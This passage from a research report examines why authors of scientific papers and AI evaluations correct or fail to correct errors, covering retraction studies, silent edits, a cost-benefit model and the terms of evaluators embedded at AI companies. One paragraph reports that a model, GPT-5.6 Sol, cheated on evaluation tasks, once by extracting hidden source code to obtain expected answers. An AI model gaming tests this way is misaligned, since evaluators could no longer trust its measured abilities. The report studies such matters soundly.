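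Journals have issued notices for only a minority of the articles criticized on PubPeer. Ortega and Delgado-Quirós (2023), in *How do journals deal with problematic articles*, used keywords to classify the comments on 17,244 articles. Comments on 14,290 of them alleged an error or misconduct, and journals had issued a notice for 21.5% of these. The share for honest errors was almost identical, at 21.1%, but they made up only about 2.5% of the articles. Most of the allegations concerned manipulated images or data. Maddi, Monneau and colleagues (2023), in *PubPeer and Self-Correction of Science*, counted only retractions and found that 5% of 93,563 articles had been retracted. Both studies measured journals' actions and not authors' replies, so neither shows how often authors accept a criticism made on the site.

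| Study | Problems raised | Public notices |
|---|---|---|
| Bik and colleagues | Duplicated images in 59 papers | 46 (78%) |
| Ortega and Delgado-Quirós | Alleged errors or misconduct in 14,290 articles | 21.5%, including expressions of concern |
| Hardwicke and colleagues | 58 published critiques | 2 (3%) |
| Goldacre and colleagues | Undeclared discrepancies in 58 trials | 1 (2%) |

One explanation for this spread is that some errors are harder to dispute than others. Anyone can see that two images are the same, but an author can argue for years about interpretation or reporting rules. Another is that some editors pushed harder for corrections. Editors at *Molecular and Cellular Biology* looked for errors and pursued them, while two of the COMPare journals refused even to print the letters. The journal with the most determined editors also had the most visible errors, so we cannot separate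 the two causes using these figures.

Publicity may also make corrections more likely. Times Higher Education's *Online exposure ‘leads to higher research paper correction rate’* (2014) describes a study by the biologist Paul Brookes, who compared life-science papers questioned on blogs with others questioned only in private. Journals corrected or retracted the first group about seven times as often. The study was observational, and the papers that critics chose to discuss publicly may have had clearer faults.

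### Who retracts their own work

*Does Science Self-Correct?*, a newsletter article on the economics of innovation, summarises a 2013 study by Lu and colleagues, which found that authors had reported the problem themselves in about 22% of retractions. The study put the retraction rate at 1.4 per 10,000 papers in biology and medicine, and lower in other fields. These figures imply about three self-reported retractions per 100,000 papers in biology and medicine, though retractions have become more common since the study.

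Outsiders often notice a problem first. *The role of PubPeer in retractions of highly-cited articles* (2026), a post on the psychologist Dorothy Bishop's blog, covers 800 papers with at least 100 citations that journals retracted or withdrew between 2021 and 2025. For 58% of them, someone had commented on PubPeer beforehand. These comments may not have caused the retractions, and papers with fewer readers probably attract fewer comments.

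For *Are female scientists underrepresented in self-retractions for honest error?* (2023), Ribeiro, Mena-Chalco and colleagues searched the database kept by Retraction Watch, a news site that tracks retractions. They read the notices for 2,906 research articles retracted for "error" between 2010 and 2021. In 464 cases (16%), the authors had asked for the retraction and blamed only an unintended mistake.

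This 16% is a share of retractions for error only. The database held nearly 40,000 retractions of every kind by April 2023, so 464 would be a little over 1% of them, although that total covers more years and more types of publication. The result is so far below 22% partly because Ribeiro and colleagues were strict. They discarded notices that mentioned an investigation or raised doubts about the data, and they tried to keep only papers with a single corresponding author. Their count may still include some authors who acted because an editor asked them to.

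The team could predict the corresponding author's gender from a first name with at least 90% confidence for 281 of the retractions. Women accounted for 25% of these corresponding authors. Authors at American institutions accounted for 31%, and a third of those were women. The team does not report how many papers with errors were written by men and by women, so these figures don't show that men are more willing to admit mistakes. A fifth of the 281 retracted papers had appeared in journals with an impact factor (a measure of how often other papers cite a journal) above 10, and the team notes that such journals tend to correct more.

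### Corrections that nobody announced

Counts of correction notices miss changes that journals make without a notice. Retraction Watch's *‘Stealth corrections’* (2024) describes one case. In March 2024 René Aquarius, a researcher in the Netherlands, pointed out on PubPeer that parts of a figure in a 2016 paper seemed to overlap. An author replied that the team was checking its original data. A month later the journal's website showed a new figure with no explanation, and a formal corrigendum followed only in July, after Aquarius had complained to the publisher, Elsevier. Even when an author cooperates, readers can be left unaware that a paper has changed.

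Of the 131 silent edits in the first study by Aquarius's team, 76 came from one cancer journal. In a February 2026 update, Aquarius and colleagues added 32 more, for a total of 163. Nineteen of these came from the publisher MDPI. In 16 cases, MDPI had moved articles out of special issues edited by one of the articles' authors. The moves lowered the proportion of editor-written articles, which a directory of open-access journals limits to 25%. MDPI denies that such a move needs a notice.

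Only eight of the new cases changed an article's content, but some of those were serious. Elsevier replaced images in several papers without saying so, then retracted the papers between four and twelve months after someone noticed. The Association for Computing Machinery, one of the main publishers in computer science, altered the introductions to three conference proceedings and removed references from them, though it had published notices of concern about the conferences' peer review.

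Other silent edits remove traces of chatbots. *Academ-AI* (2024) lists articles from which publishers deleted "Regenerate response", a ChatGPT button label that authors had evidently copied along with the text. In one case the publisher added a note that mentioned "minor changes" without specifying them.

Tom Heyman, who wrote one of the 13 loss-of-confidence statements and has studied correction notices in psychology, told Retraction Watch that silent edits often seem to involve important changes, while public notices regularly describe the changes as minor. If he is right, public notices make published errors look less serious than they are. Rohrer sees no harm in silent edits to trivial details, such as the middle initial missing from one of her own papers.

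This evidence doesn't show how common silent edits are, because Aquarius and colleagues found their cases by searching PubPeer and asking other investigators, and a silent edit can be detected only if someone has kept the earlier version. They assume they have found a small minority of cases. It is also often unclear whether the author or the publisher wanted to avoid a correction notice.

### What carries over to AI evaluation

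The 78% from *Molecular and Cellular Biology* is probably far too high an estimate for AI evaluations. A journal editor can write to the authors, keep asking, and publish a notice if they refuse. Most AI evaluations appear in places where nobody has that job. *Preprint Déjà Vu* (2017), a Q&A on how arXiv works, says moderators could force a correction or retraction but do so for fewer than 0.1% of submissions.

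Preprints in biology and medicine are a closer parallel to AI safety evaluations than journal articles are. Their authors seldom use the comment section to discuss errors. *Characterization of Comments About bioRxiv and medRxiv Preprints* covers 1,482 comments on 1,026 preprints. At least 694 came from readers with criticisms, corrections or suggestions. Authors wrote 165, most often to give news about publication. Some may have corrected their preprints without replying, but the researchers did not compare versions.

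The lack of an editor also removes an obstacle to correction. *JAMA* could keep a critic's letter out of print, but a critic of a public benchmark can usually report a fault in its repository, where other users will see it. The benchmark's authors can fix the code the same day without anyone's permission.

The survey's 17% should not be applied to AI evaluation either. Over half of those cases involved questionable research practices, and most of the people who kept quiet were unsure that anything was wrong. A wrong answer key or a broken grader is more like Strand's faulty timer, because the author can test it to find out. Uncertainty should therefore be a less common reason for silence in AI evaluation. The belief that nobody is paying attention probably matters just as much, as it did for one of the developers Li and colleagues interviewed.

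Silent edits should be easier to study in AI than in journals. A researcher could count the changes to a grader or an answer key in a public repository's history and check which ones the authors announced. Leaderboards and system cards often have no such public history, so a researcher would have to save copies in advance.

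## Does admitting an error damage an author's reputation?

In the loss-of-confidence survey, about a quarter of the scientists who had not made their doubts public said they worried about how others would see them. The survey's organisers suggest in Social Science Space's *Research Ethics* (2021) that such worries may be exaggerated, since psychologists have reacted well to recent high-profile admissions in their field.

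Most of the evidence comes from retractions, which are public and dated, so researchers can compare an author's record before and after. Authors who report their own errors seem to lose few or no citations to their other work. It is much less clear whether reporting the error protects them, or whether their jobs and funding are equally safe.

### Citations to the author's other papers

*The Retraction Penalty* (Lu, Jin and colleagues, 2013) examined whether a retraction hurts the author as well as the retracted paper. The study looked at citations to the author's earlier papers that were still in good standing. Those papers had not changed, so if they began to be cited less, the likely reason is that other scientists trusted the author less.

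The team took 667 retracted papers from the Web of Science, a large citation index, and left out authors with more than one retraction. This left 1,737 authors with about 26 earlier papers each. The team matched each earlier paper with two controls from the same field and publication year that had nearly the same number of citations up to the date of the retraction, one slightly more and one slightly fewer. Suppose a paper and its controls each received 20 citations a year before the retraction. If the controls then receive 18 a year as they age, and the author's paper receives 17, the retraction accounts for one of the three citations a year that the paper lost.

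When the authors had not reported the problem themselves, their earlier papers were cited 6.9% less than the controls on average. The loss was 4.7% in the first two years and 12.5% after five years or more. This is small for each paper, but after five years an author's earlier papers together were losing 5.4 citations a year, compared with 2.9 for the average retracted paper.

When authors reported the error themselves, their earlier papers showed no statistically significant loss of citations. The estimated effect was slightly positive at first and close to zero after five years. Citations to the retracted paper itself still fell by 86%, compared with 82% in the other cases. Only about a fifth of retractions were self-reported, so the estimate for this group is less precise, and a small loss could have gone undetected.

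### Honest mistakes and misconduct

In *The Career Effects of Scandal*, however, Azoulay, Bonatti and Krieger (2015) found that after a retraction, citations to a scientist's earlier papers fell by 10.7% relative to controls. They compared 376 members of American medical faculties who had had a paper retracted with 759 who had published an adjacent article in the same journal issue. They excluded earlier papers on the same narrow topic as the retracted one, because scientists might have lost confidence in the topic rather than the person.

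Misconduct cost an author 17.6% and an honest mistake 8.2%. The gap between the two is only just significant, and only on a one-sided test. Azoulay and colleagues also divided the scientists by their standing before the retraction. Converted to percentages, the falls in citations were:

| Standing before the retraction | Honest mistake | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| Top quarter by citations | 7.6% | 17.4% |
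| Other three quarters by citations | 9.2% | 9.5% |
| Top quarter by research funding | 2.7% | 18.1% |
| Other three quarters by research funding | 12.6% | 14.1% |

Misconduct damaged eminent scientists' reputations much more than a mistake did, and this difference held up in further tests. Most of the other differences could be due to chance, including the suggestive one between well-funded scientists, whose reputations barely suffered after a mistake, and everyone else.

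Azoulay and colleagues explain the pattern with a model of how scientists judge a peer's reliability. A scientist is either reliable or unreliable, and peers believe with probability *p* that this one is reliable. Unreliable scientists have retractions α times as often as reliable ones. After a retraction, by Bayes' rule, *p* becomes *p*/(*p* + (1 − *p*)α). If α is 2, peers who were 80% confident in someone become 67% confident, and those who were 95% confident become 90% confident. If α is 25, as it might be for fraud, their confidence falls to 14% and 43%. A good reputation therefore protects a scientist against mildly bad news, but much less against a scandal.

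The model doesn't distinguish between errors reported by the author and those reported by others, but it can be extended to do so. Suppose unreliable scientists make four times as many serious errors but are only a quarter as likely to report each one. Both groups would then retract their own work equally often, α would be 1, and colleagues could learn nothing about an author from a self-reported retraction. That would produce the zero that Lu and colleagues found, even if nobody gave the author credit for honesty. The protection would also depend on unreliable scientists not reporting their errors. If everyone reported every error, α would rise to 4 and admitting an error would start to damage an author's reputation.

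The two studies do not contradict each other. Lu and colleagues sorted retractions by who reported the problem. Azoulay and colleagues sorted them by what had gone wrong, so the retractions they classed as honest mistakes include many that someone else exposed. Neither study compared authors who reported their own mistakes with authors whose similar mistakes were exposed by others.

### Who stops publishing

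Researchers' old papers can keep being cited even after they leave science, so Memon, Makovi and AlShebli (2023), in *Characterizing the effect of retractions on publishing careers*, tracked whether 14,579 authors who had papers retracted between 1990 and 2015 left the field. Two of the three researchers had been through a retraction themselves, which they say inspired the study.

Of the retracted authors who had stopped publishing by 2020, 45.9% stopped in the year of the retraction or the year before. That figure excludes retracted authors who were still publishing. Some of those who stopped would have done so anyway, since many people publish only a paper or two as students. But when the team paired 2,743 of the retracted authors with similar scientists who had no retraction, the retracted authors stopped publishing earlier.

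Authors within about three years of their first publication were much more likely to leave than experienced ones. Online attention also seemed to matter, since authors left sooner when their retracted papers attracted a lot of it, but three-quarters of the papers attracted none in the six months before and after the retraction. Authors whose papers were retracted for a mistake were less likely to leave around the time of the retraction than those whose papers were retracted for misconduct or plagiarism.

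Those who went on publishing kept more of their old collaborators and gained more new ones over the next five years than comparable scientists, though the old collaborators who stayed tended to be less senior and to have published less. The team found no clear difference of this kind after retractions for mistakes. Authors who kept publishing had larger networks whether they or the journal had led the retraction. But this comparison leaves out everyone who quit, so it cannot show whether authors who lead their own retraction are less likely to quit.

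Other work also suggests that junior scientists are at greater risk. *The Reverse Matthew Effect* (Jin, Jones and colleagues, 2013) found that misconduct hardly reduced citations to the earlier work of eminent co-authors. According to Azoulay and colleagues, a later version of the study shows that junior co-authors often suffer badly, and that some careers end abruptly. Azoulay and colleagues themselves found that eminent scientists lose the most after misconduct, but they compared established scientists from different teams, while Jin and colleagues compared members of the same team. Jin and colleagues excluded self-reported errors, so their results don't show whether it is safe for a doctoral student to admit one.

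### How scientists judge a colleague who admits an error

Experiments can hold the error constant and change only the author's response. In *The Reputational Consequences of Failed Replications and Wrongness Admission among Scientists*, Fetterman and Sassenberg (2015) asked 281 published scientists to imagine that another laboratory had twice failed to reproduce a finding and had written about it publicly. Half imagined that the finding was their own and half that it was someone else's. In each half, some read that the original scientist had posted "it looks like I was wrong about the effect", and the rest read that the scientist still believed in the finding.

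Participants then rated the damage to the scientist's reputation from 1 to 5, where 5 is the worst. Those judging someone else gave an average of 2.09 if the scientist admitted being wrong and 2.38 if not. Admitting the error made people less inclined to suspect dubious methods in the original study and improved their opinion of the person as a scientist. It made no significant difference to whether they would want to work or socialise with the person.

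People who imagined their own finding failing rated the damage to reputation higher (2.87) than people judging others did (2.24). Fetterman and Sassenberg conclude that scientists overestimate the harm, but people may instead exaggerate their own tolerance in surveys. *The Reproducibility Movement in Psychology*, a paper on gender and failed replications, cites evidence that researchers' fear may be justified.

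*Scientists’ Reputations Are Based on Getting It Right, Not Being Right* (Ebersole, Axt and Nosek, 2016) reports a study in which 4,786 American adults rated a fictional researcher who had published an interesting result. Their opinion of the researcher's ability and ethics fell somewhat if another scientist failed to replicate the result, but rose if the researcher then agreed that it might be wrong. In another version, the researcher failed to replicate their own result. Publishing that failure raised ratings of ability by 0.26 standard deviations and of ethics by 0.44, while dismissing it lowered them by 0.34 and 0.29. A sample of 313 psychology researchers gave similar answers.

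These results are encouraging for an author whose error is already public. They do not show whether admitting a flaw that nobody else knows about would harm an author's reputation more than keeping quiet, because neither experiment compared admitting an error with successfully hiding it. In the first, the alternative to admitting the error was denying it in public. In the second, respondents knew that the researcher had dismissed the failure, whereas real colleagues would not know about a hidden flaw and so could not think less of the author for hiding it.

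Both studies also depend on what people say about imaginary cases. Fetterman and Sassenberg recruited largely through Twitter and psychology mailing lists, and they acknowledge that participants may have described how scientists ought to react. Approval also may not lead to a job. Ebersole and colleagues asked the psychology researchers to compare a scientist whose results are boring but certain with one whose results are exciting but uncertain. By wide margins, they considered the first the better and more ethical scientist but expected the second to be more likely to get and keep a job.

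### What authors feared and what happened to them

Daniele Fanelli, who studies research integrity, and his colleagues interviewed 14 scientists in northern and western Europe about papers retracted for honest error. All 14 had feared for their reputations and careers, and many had found the process very stressful. Yet all said their reputations had not suffered, and some thought theirs had improved. The interviewer in Retraction Watch's *Authors who retract for honest error say they aren’t penalized* (2017) notes that the scientists were surprised to face no bad consequences.

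Most of the 14 had asked the journal for a correction, and the editors decided on a retraction instead. All 14 had also agreed to talk about it, and anyone whose career had collapsed would have been harder to find and perhaps less willing to talk. Even if they had been a random sample, finding no harm among 14 people would be compatible with harm to about one in five.

A larger survey found more bitterness. Kovacs, Varga and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the black box of article retractions*, heard from 97 authors of papers retracted because of data-handling errors. Of these, 46 (47%) rated their stress at 6 on a scale from 0 to 6, where 6 meant "extreme stress". One was pleasantly surprised when the journal let the team submit a corrected paper. Others said colleagues had called them self-saboteurs. Some swore never to ask for a retraction again, and one now teaches students never to admit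 an error.

Only 4.7% of the authors who received the survey began to answer it, and those with the strongest feelings may have been the most likely to respond. The survey also did not measure reputation, so an author could have suffered extreme stress and kept everyone's respect. But the stress itself is harmful, and authors who warn their students against honesty may discourage people who could have admitted an error safely.

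Part of the fear comes from the word "retraction". According to American Scientist's *Retraction Reactions*, many publishers and scientists still see retraction mainly as a last resort for wrongdoing. Retraction Watch's *Poll* (2016) describes Fanelli's proposal that journals let authors sign a retraction only if they had requested it unprompted because of a documented flaw, which would let readers tell honest authors from cheats.

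The evidence so far suggests that authors who admit an error expect more damage to their reputation than they suffer. The same may not be true of authors who stay silent.

### Who chooses to come forward

Authors decide for themselves whether to report an error, and those who do probably differ from those who do not. The matched controls in the study by Lu and colleagues show how each group fared compared with similar papers by authors without a retraction, but they do not make self-reported errors comparable with errors that came out in some other way.

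Self-reported errors are probably more innocent than those reported by others, as Lu and colleagues acknowledge. A person who invented data has little reason to write to the journal. *Plagiarism and unethical practices in literature* summarises a study by Nath and colleagues of 395 retractions from 1982 to 2002. Authors were more likely to have made the retraction themselves when the cause was a mistake, and retractions for mistakes came sooner, after an average of 2.0 years compared with 3.3 for misconduct. Some of the apparent reward for self-reporting must therefore come from the difference between a mistake and fraud.

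Authors who come forward may also have stronger reputations to begin with. The evidence is indirect because it compares retractions for error with retractions for misconduct, rather than self-reported errors with other errors. In *Retractions in Rheumatology*, papers retracted for error had appeared in journals with a median impact factor of 3.3, compared with 2.9 for misconduct. *Characteristics of retracted biomedical research papers from Latin American institutions* reports that 12.8% of papers retracted for error came from journals outside a major citation index, compared with 32.4% of those retracted for misconduct.

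Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that women may be more reluctant to retract their own papers because they expect a harsher reaction. If they are right to expect one, the authors who would suffer most don't admit their errors, and studies of those who do understate the risk for everyone else.

It is unclear which authors count as having reported their own errors. Lu and colleagues classified 22% of retractions as self-reported, while Memon and colleagues, who read 1,250 retraction notices, found that authors had led 48%. The gap may partly reflect the teams' different samples, but an author can also lead a retraction after someone else has found the error.

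Finally, Azoulay and colleagues point out that citations do not capture lost grants, collaborations or chances to publish. Their example is Charles Glueck, a prominent heart-disease researcher whom the US National Institutes of Health censured for misconduct in 1987. He lost his university post but found another and was still doing research in 2014, though he never again received funding from the Institutes. Glueck's case involved misconduct, however, and none of these studies measures how often people lose a grant or a job after honestly admitting an error.

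### Machine learning and AI safety

None of this research measures what happens to people who correct an AI safety evaluation. Lu and colleagues covered science as a whole, Azoulay and colleagues studied medical faculties, and the two experiments drew mainly on psychologists and the American public. Memon and colleagues included conference papers, but most of their sample came from journals, and they reported no separate results for machine learning.

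The consequences for an evaluation's authors could well be milder, because most of the flaws described earlier call for an erratum rather than a retraction. *Self-correction in science* reports that a retraction cuts a paper's citations by more than half, whereas a failed replication seems to have little or no effect. A broken grader is also easy to explain as an honest mistake. But the citation records of established professors offer little reassurance to a student about to look for a first job, and Memon and colleagues' results suggest that people at that stage have the most to lose.

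AI evaluation may offer a better way to study this question because many benchmarks reuse data from earlier ones. When a mistake in shared data affects several teams, a researcher could compare the careers of authors who announced it with those of authors who waited for someone else to point it out. All of them would have had the same error, although they would still have chosen whether to speak up.

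## Why would an author who knows of a flaw leave it uncorrected?

An author may leave a known flaw uncorrected out of fear for their reputation, because correcting it takes work and usually brings little reward, or because nobody else seems likely to notice. A simple model that weighs the benefits of a correction against its drawbacks can show how these reasons combine. The model and its numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real quantities for AI safety evaluations.

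Suppose an author knows of a flaw and considers only their own interests. Fixing it costs *C* in time and money, and reporting it costs *S* in reputation. The correction also brings the author some benefit *B*, such as thanks or a publication. If the author stays silent, someone else exposes the flaw with probability *p*, and exposure costs the author *E*. Correcting therefore costs *C* + *S* − *B*, while silence costs *pE* on average, and the author corrects the flaw when

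*C* + *S* − *B* < *pE*

Let *C* be 10, *S* 2 and *E* 20, in arbitrary units:

| Chance of exposure (*p*) | Benefit (*B*) | Cost of correcting | Expected cost of silence | Author's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 12 | 2 | Stay silent |
| 0.7 | 0 | 12 | 14 | Correct |
| 0.1 | 11 | 1 | 2 | Correct |

Without any benefit, the author corrects only if the chance of exposure is above 12/20, or 60%.

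This sum leaves out the harm to people who rely on the evaluation. If a wrong score leads a company to release a dangerous system, the harm might be thousands of units, but at a 10% chance of exposure the author would still stay silent to save 10 units. Harm can matter indirectly, because more people look for mistakes in a widely used test. But a report that influences one important decision may have very few readers.

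The same reasoning explains silent edits. A silent edit also takes 10 units of effort, but it avoids the 2 units of lost reputation. If an author would lose 20 units by being caught, a silent edit leaves them better off than an open correction whenever the chance of being caught is below 10%.

The author acts on the reputational harm they expect, which may be greater than the real harm. With *S* at 2, fear for reputation has little effect, since removing it would lower the break-even chance of exposure only from 60% to 50%. But an anxious author who put *S* at 10 would expect to lose 20 by correcting, as much as from certain exposure, and so would never correct.

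Most people are less selfish than the model assumes. Simine Vazire and Christopher Chabris, two of the psychologists who publicly lost confidence in their own findings, admitted to choices that readers could hardly have discovered. Their *p* was close to zero, so a purely self-interested author would have said nothing. The model is therefore a poor guide to how many authors stay silent, but it is more useful for working out which circumstances make a correction less likely.

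### Authors who do not know, or do not agree

An author cannot decide whether to correct a flaw they have not noticed. ScienceAgentBench had 12 defects that its authors did not know about until BenchGuard found them, so nobody could fairly accuse its authors of hiding anything.

Many authors probably only suspect a flaw. In the loss-of-confidence survey, the most common reason for not going public was uncertainty about the problem. Suppose an author thinks there is an even chance that a flaw is real, and that finding out would take 3 of the 10 units of work. If the chance of exposure is 70%, the author loses 7 units on average by ignoring the suspicion and 7.5 by investigating it, which takes 3 units and, half the time, another 9 to finish the repair and report it. So an author who would correct a known flaw might not check a suspected one. Checking could also make exposure more embarrassing,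 because an author who has confirmed a flaw can no longer claim not to have known about it.

Others know about a criticism and reject it, sometimes with good reason. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, tried to estimate the length of software tasks that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time, where length is how long the task takes a person. The model cheated often, in one task by extracting hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR (2026) counted such attempts as failures, its standard method, and got 11.3 hours. Discarding them gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours.

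METR published all three figures and considered none of them robust. If it had published only the first, a critic might have demanded a correction, and METR could have refused because it thought its scoring rule was right. A bug that lets a model read the answer is a flaw under any of the three rules, but people can honestly disagree about how to score a model that exploits it.

### What discourages corrections in AI evaluation

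Several conditions in AI evaluation could discourage authors from correcting even a confirmed flaw. In the table, "documented" means that someone has reported the condition itself. No study has shown that any of these conditions led an author to leave a known flaw uncorrected, so that effect is conjecture in every row.

| Condition | Effect in the model | Status of the condition |
|---|---|---|
| Students and contractors move on | Raises *C*, lowers *E* | Conjectured |
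| Grants end | Raises *C* | Conjectured, though developers do report a lack of money |
| Venues reward new benchmarks | Lowers *B* | Partly documented |
| Reruns are costly | Raises *C* | Documented for a capability benchmark |
| Old scores stop being comparable | Raises *C* | Documented for VLA-Arena |
| Test items are secret | Lowers *p*, raises *C* | Secrecy documented, added cost conjectured |
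| New models replace the ones tested | Lowers *p* and *B* | Replacement documented, loss of interest conjectured |

If a doctoral student writes a grader and then takes a job elsewhere, a colleague has to learn how the code works before repairing it. The student also has less to lose if the flaw is exposed. Exposure might do 5 units of harm to someone who has left research, instead of 20, and then even certain exposure would harm them less than a correction, which does 12. A contractor whose name never appeared on the paper might lose nothing.

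The end of a grant has a similar effect, since any later repairs to the evaluation may be unpaid. The developers Li and colleagues interviewed mentioned money, but not in connection with known flaws. In *Benchmarking is Broken*, Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues (2025) warn that private benchmarks depend on "discretionary labor, and sustained funding". They also observe that LiveBench, which regularly adds new questions, relies heavily on its creators' goodwill. Theirs is a position paper, so it offers arguments rather than measurements.

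The evidence on rewards is a little better. Wohnig and colleagues write that machine-learning researchers give work on datasets less status than work on new models, and Li's interviewees complained of weak incentives. According to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), researchers now create and solve new benchmarks "with clockwork regularity". A new benchmark can become a conference paper, while a repaired answer key usually becomes only a new version of an old paper. But nobody seems to have compared how conferences treat new benchmarks and repairs, so the conferences' part in the problem is still partly a guess.

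The cost of a correction depends heavily on the kind of flaw. If an answer key is wrong, the author can re-score saved responses, much as Jiang did with the robot recordings. If the test environment is broken, the models have to redo the tasks. Wohnig and colleagues cite reports of companies spending hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to get top scores on ARC-AGI, a reasoning benchmark. Safety tests with one short reply per question are far cheaper to repeat, but tests of agents on long tasks could be expensive.

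An author can still warn readers without rerunning anything. If writing a warning takes 1 unit of effort and spares the author the harm of exposure, the chance of exposure at which acting becomes worthwhile falls from 60% to 15%. Expensive reruns therefore explain why scores stay wrong better than they explain why authors say nothing.

Comparability is a more awkward problem, because a good repair can make a benchmark less useful for a while. VLA-Arena's maintainers, for example, replaced their faulty grader without re-scoring most of the leaderboard. To keep scores comparable, an author has to re-score every entry, keep two rankings or delete the old results, and teams that drop down the ranking may object. Users may also prefer the faulty version because earlier papers report scores on it. These problems might make an author hesitate, but there is no evidence that they are why VLA-Arena's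 maintainers left the old scores in place.

Benchmark authors often keep test items secret so that companies cannot train models on them. Publishing tests about weapons could also spread harmful information. But outsiders cannot check the answer key of a secret test. Wohnig and colleagues point out that whoever runs a private benchmark has sole control over access, updates and scoring. Secrecy may also make a good erratum harder to write, because the author may have to reveal a question to explain why its answer was wrong, and the question could then no longer be used as a secret test item.

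Developers also replace models quickly. Anthropic published system cards for both Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 in 2026, so anyone who found a mistake in the first card late in the year would have been correcting a claim about an outdated model. Fewer people are likely to check such a claim or thank the author for fixing it. The old figure can still mislead people who use it to judge whether newer models are safer. Wohnig and colleagues make the related point that benchmarks continue to influence researchers' views and citations after interest in them has faded.

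### Evaluators who need a company's cooperation

Outside evaluators face a further difficulty because they often depend on the company whose systems they test. Most importantly, they need access, since nobody can test an unreleased model without its developer's help. Money matters too, though the leading evaluators try to limit their dependence on company funding. METR is funded by donations, but AI companies have given it access and tokens, the units they use to meter model use. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, is taking no payment from OpenAI for its current assessment, although OpenAI is covering the computing costs.

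METR did its early work on GPT-4 and Claude under non-disclosure agreements. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* explains that METR then had no right to tell anyone outside the companies what it had found. It therefore could not have corrected a mistake in public.

By June 2026, when METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, it could publish if OpenAI's communications and legal teams approved the post. OpenAI could legally block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR writes that both sides understood the review as a check for confidential material, and that the review did not lead it to change its conclusions or tone. It considers such reviews reasonable but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

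#### Anthropic's terms

In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions. But EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the company can require them to redact certain sensitive findings. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) justifies not publishing everything on the grounds that some information could help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive.

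Three weeks later METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. The evaluators write that they could freely share their highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic told them it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

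Such redactions make outsiders less likely to find a mistake. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust its choice among them. The conclusions were also important. METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate, and estimated, with substantial uncertainty, that AI caused most of the acceleration.

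A British House of Commons committee asked for the full report. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December for the same commercial reason. He acknowledged that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work" and called this a trade-off the company continues to assess. Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, replied the same day that the argument against publication did not rule out showing the report to the committee in confidence, and asked for a copy by 11 December.

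#### OpenAI's terms

OpenAI announced its own pilot in November 2026, with METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive. Transluce says its access is not at that level.

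Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a plan for its staff to spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's alignment evaluations, which test for behaviour such as deception. OpenAI will see the report before release and can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can say publicly if the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted findings and can hear disputes.

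Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models secretly work against their developers, has a team of six at OpenAI for four months. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms of the arrangement. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but "not simply because a finding is unfavorable". Apollo cannot publish anything it learned from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits an essential part of the agreement.

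OpenAI can also ask for delays. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* provides for "responsible disclosure periods". The term comes from computer security, where someone who finds a weakness gives the developer time to fix it before telling the public. The need for time to make a fix is a good reason to delay news of a way around a model's safeguards, but a much weaker reason to delay an erratum about a wrong percentage.

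#### What the terms mean for corrections

Transluce's published terms do not mention corrections to a finished report, and two of the conditions at OpenAI could make one difficult. First, access ends. If a Transluce researcher found a broken grader two months after the pilot, they might be unable to rerun the test, at least until the fuller assessment the two organisations plan for early 2027. Second, a rule limits what evaluators can publish from conversations. If an OpenAI engineer mentioned that Apollo had tested the wrong version of a model, Apollo could not publish that explanation until OpenAI confirmed it or Apollo found its own proof.

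Evaluators may also worry that companies won't invite them back. A month before Anthropic announced its arrangement, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR could not hold the company to account, because Anthropic could revoke whatever authority METR had. Gyges also pointed to METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies.

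If evaluators do worry about access, they should be less willing to correct a report that understated a model's danger than one that overstated it. Suppose an evaluator loses 5 units by annoying a company and gains 5 by pleasing it. An evaluator who had understated the danger would lose 17 units by correcting the report, and would do so only if the chance of exposure were above 85%. One who had overstated it would lose 7, and would correct at anything above 35%. Published corrections would then be skewed toward those that make companies look safer. Nobody has tested this, but a researcher could compare how often evaluators correct each kind of error.

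At least one case suggests that dependence on access need not lead to secrecy. METR (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, then wrote an updated review to cover changes it expected Anthropic to make. It published both reviews, each with an appendix listing the differences between them. METR was responding to a change in Anthropic's report rather than admitting a mistake of its own, but readers could still see exactly how its opinion had changed.

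## What happened when evaluation authors did correct themselves?

METR has also corrected an outright mistake in its best-known measurement. Three prominent benchmarks, FrontierMath, Terminal-Bench and Humanity's Last Exam, have dealt publicly with flaws too. All four tests measure capability rather than harmful behaviour. METR's comes closest to a safety evaluation, because METR prioritises models whose results will help people judge the risks of AI systems acting on their own.

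### METR's time horizons

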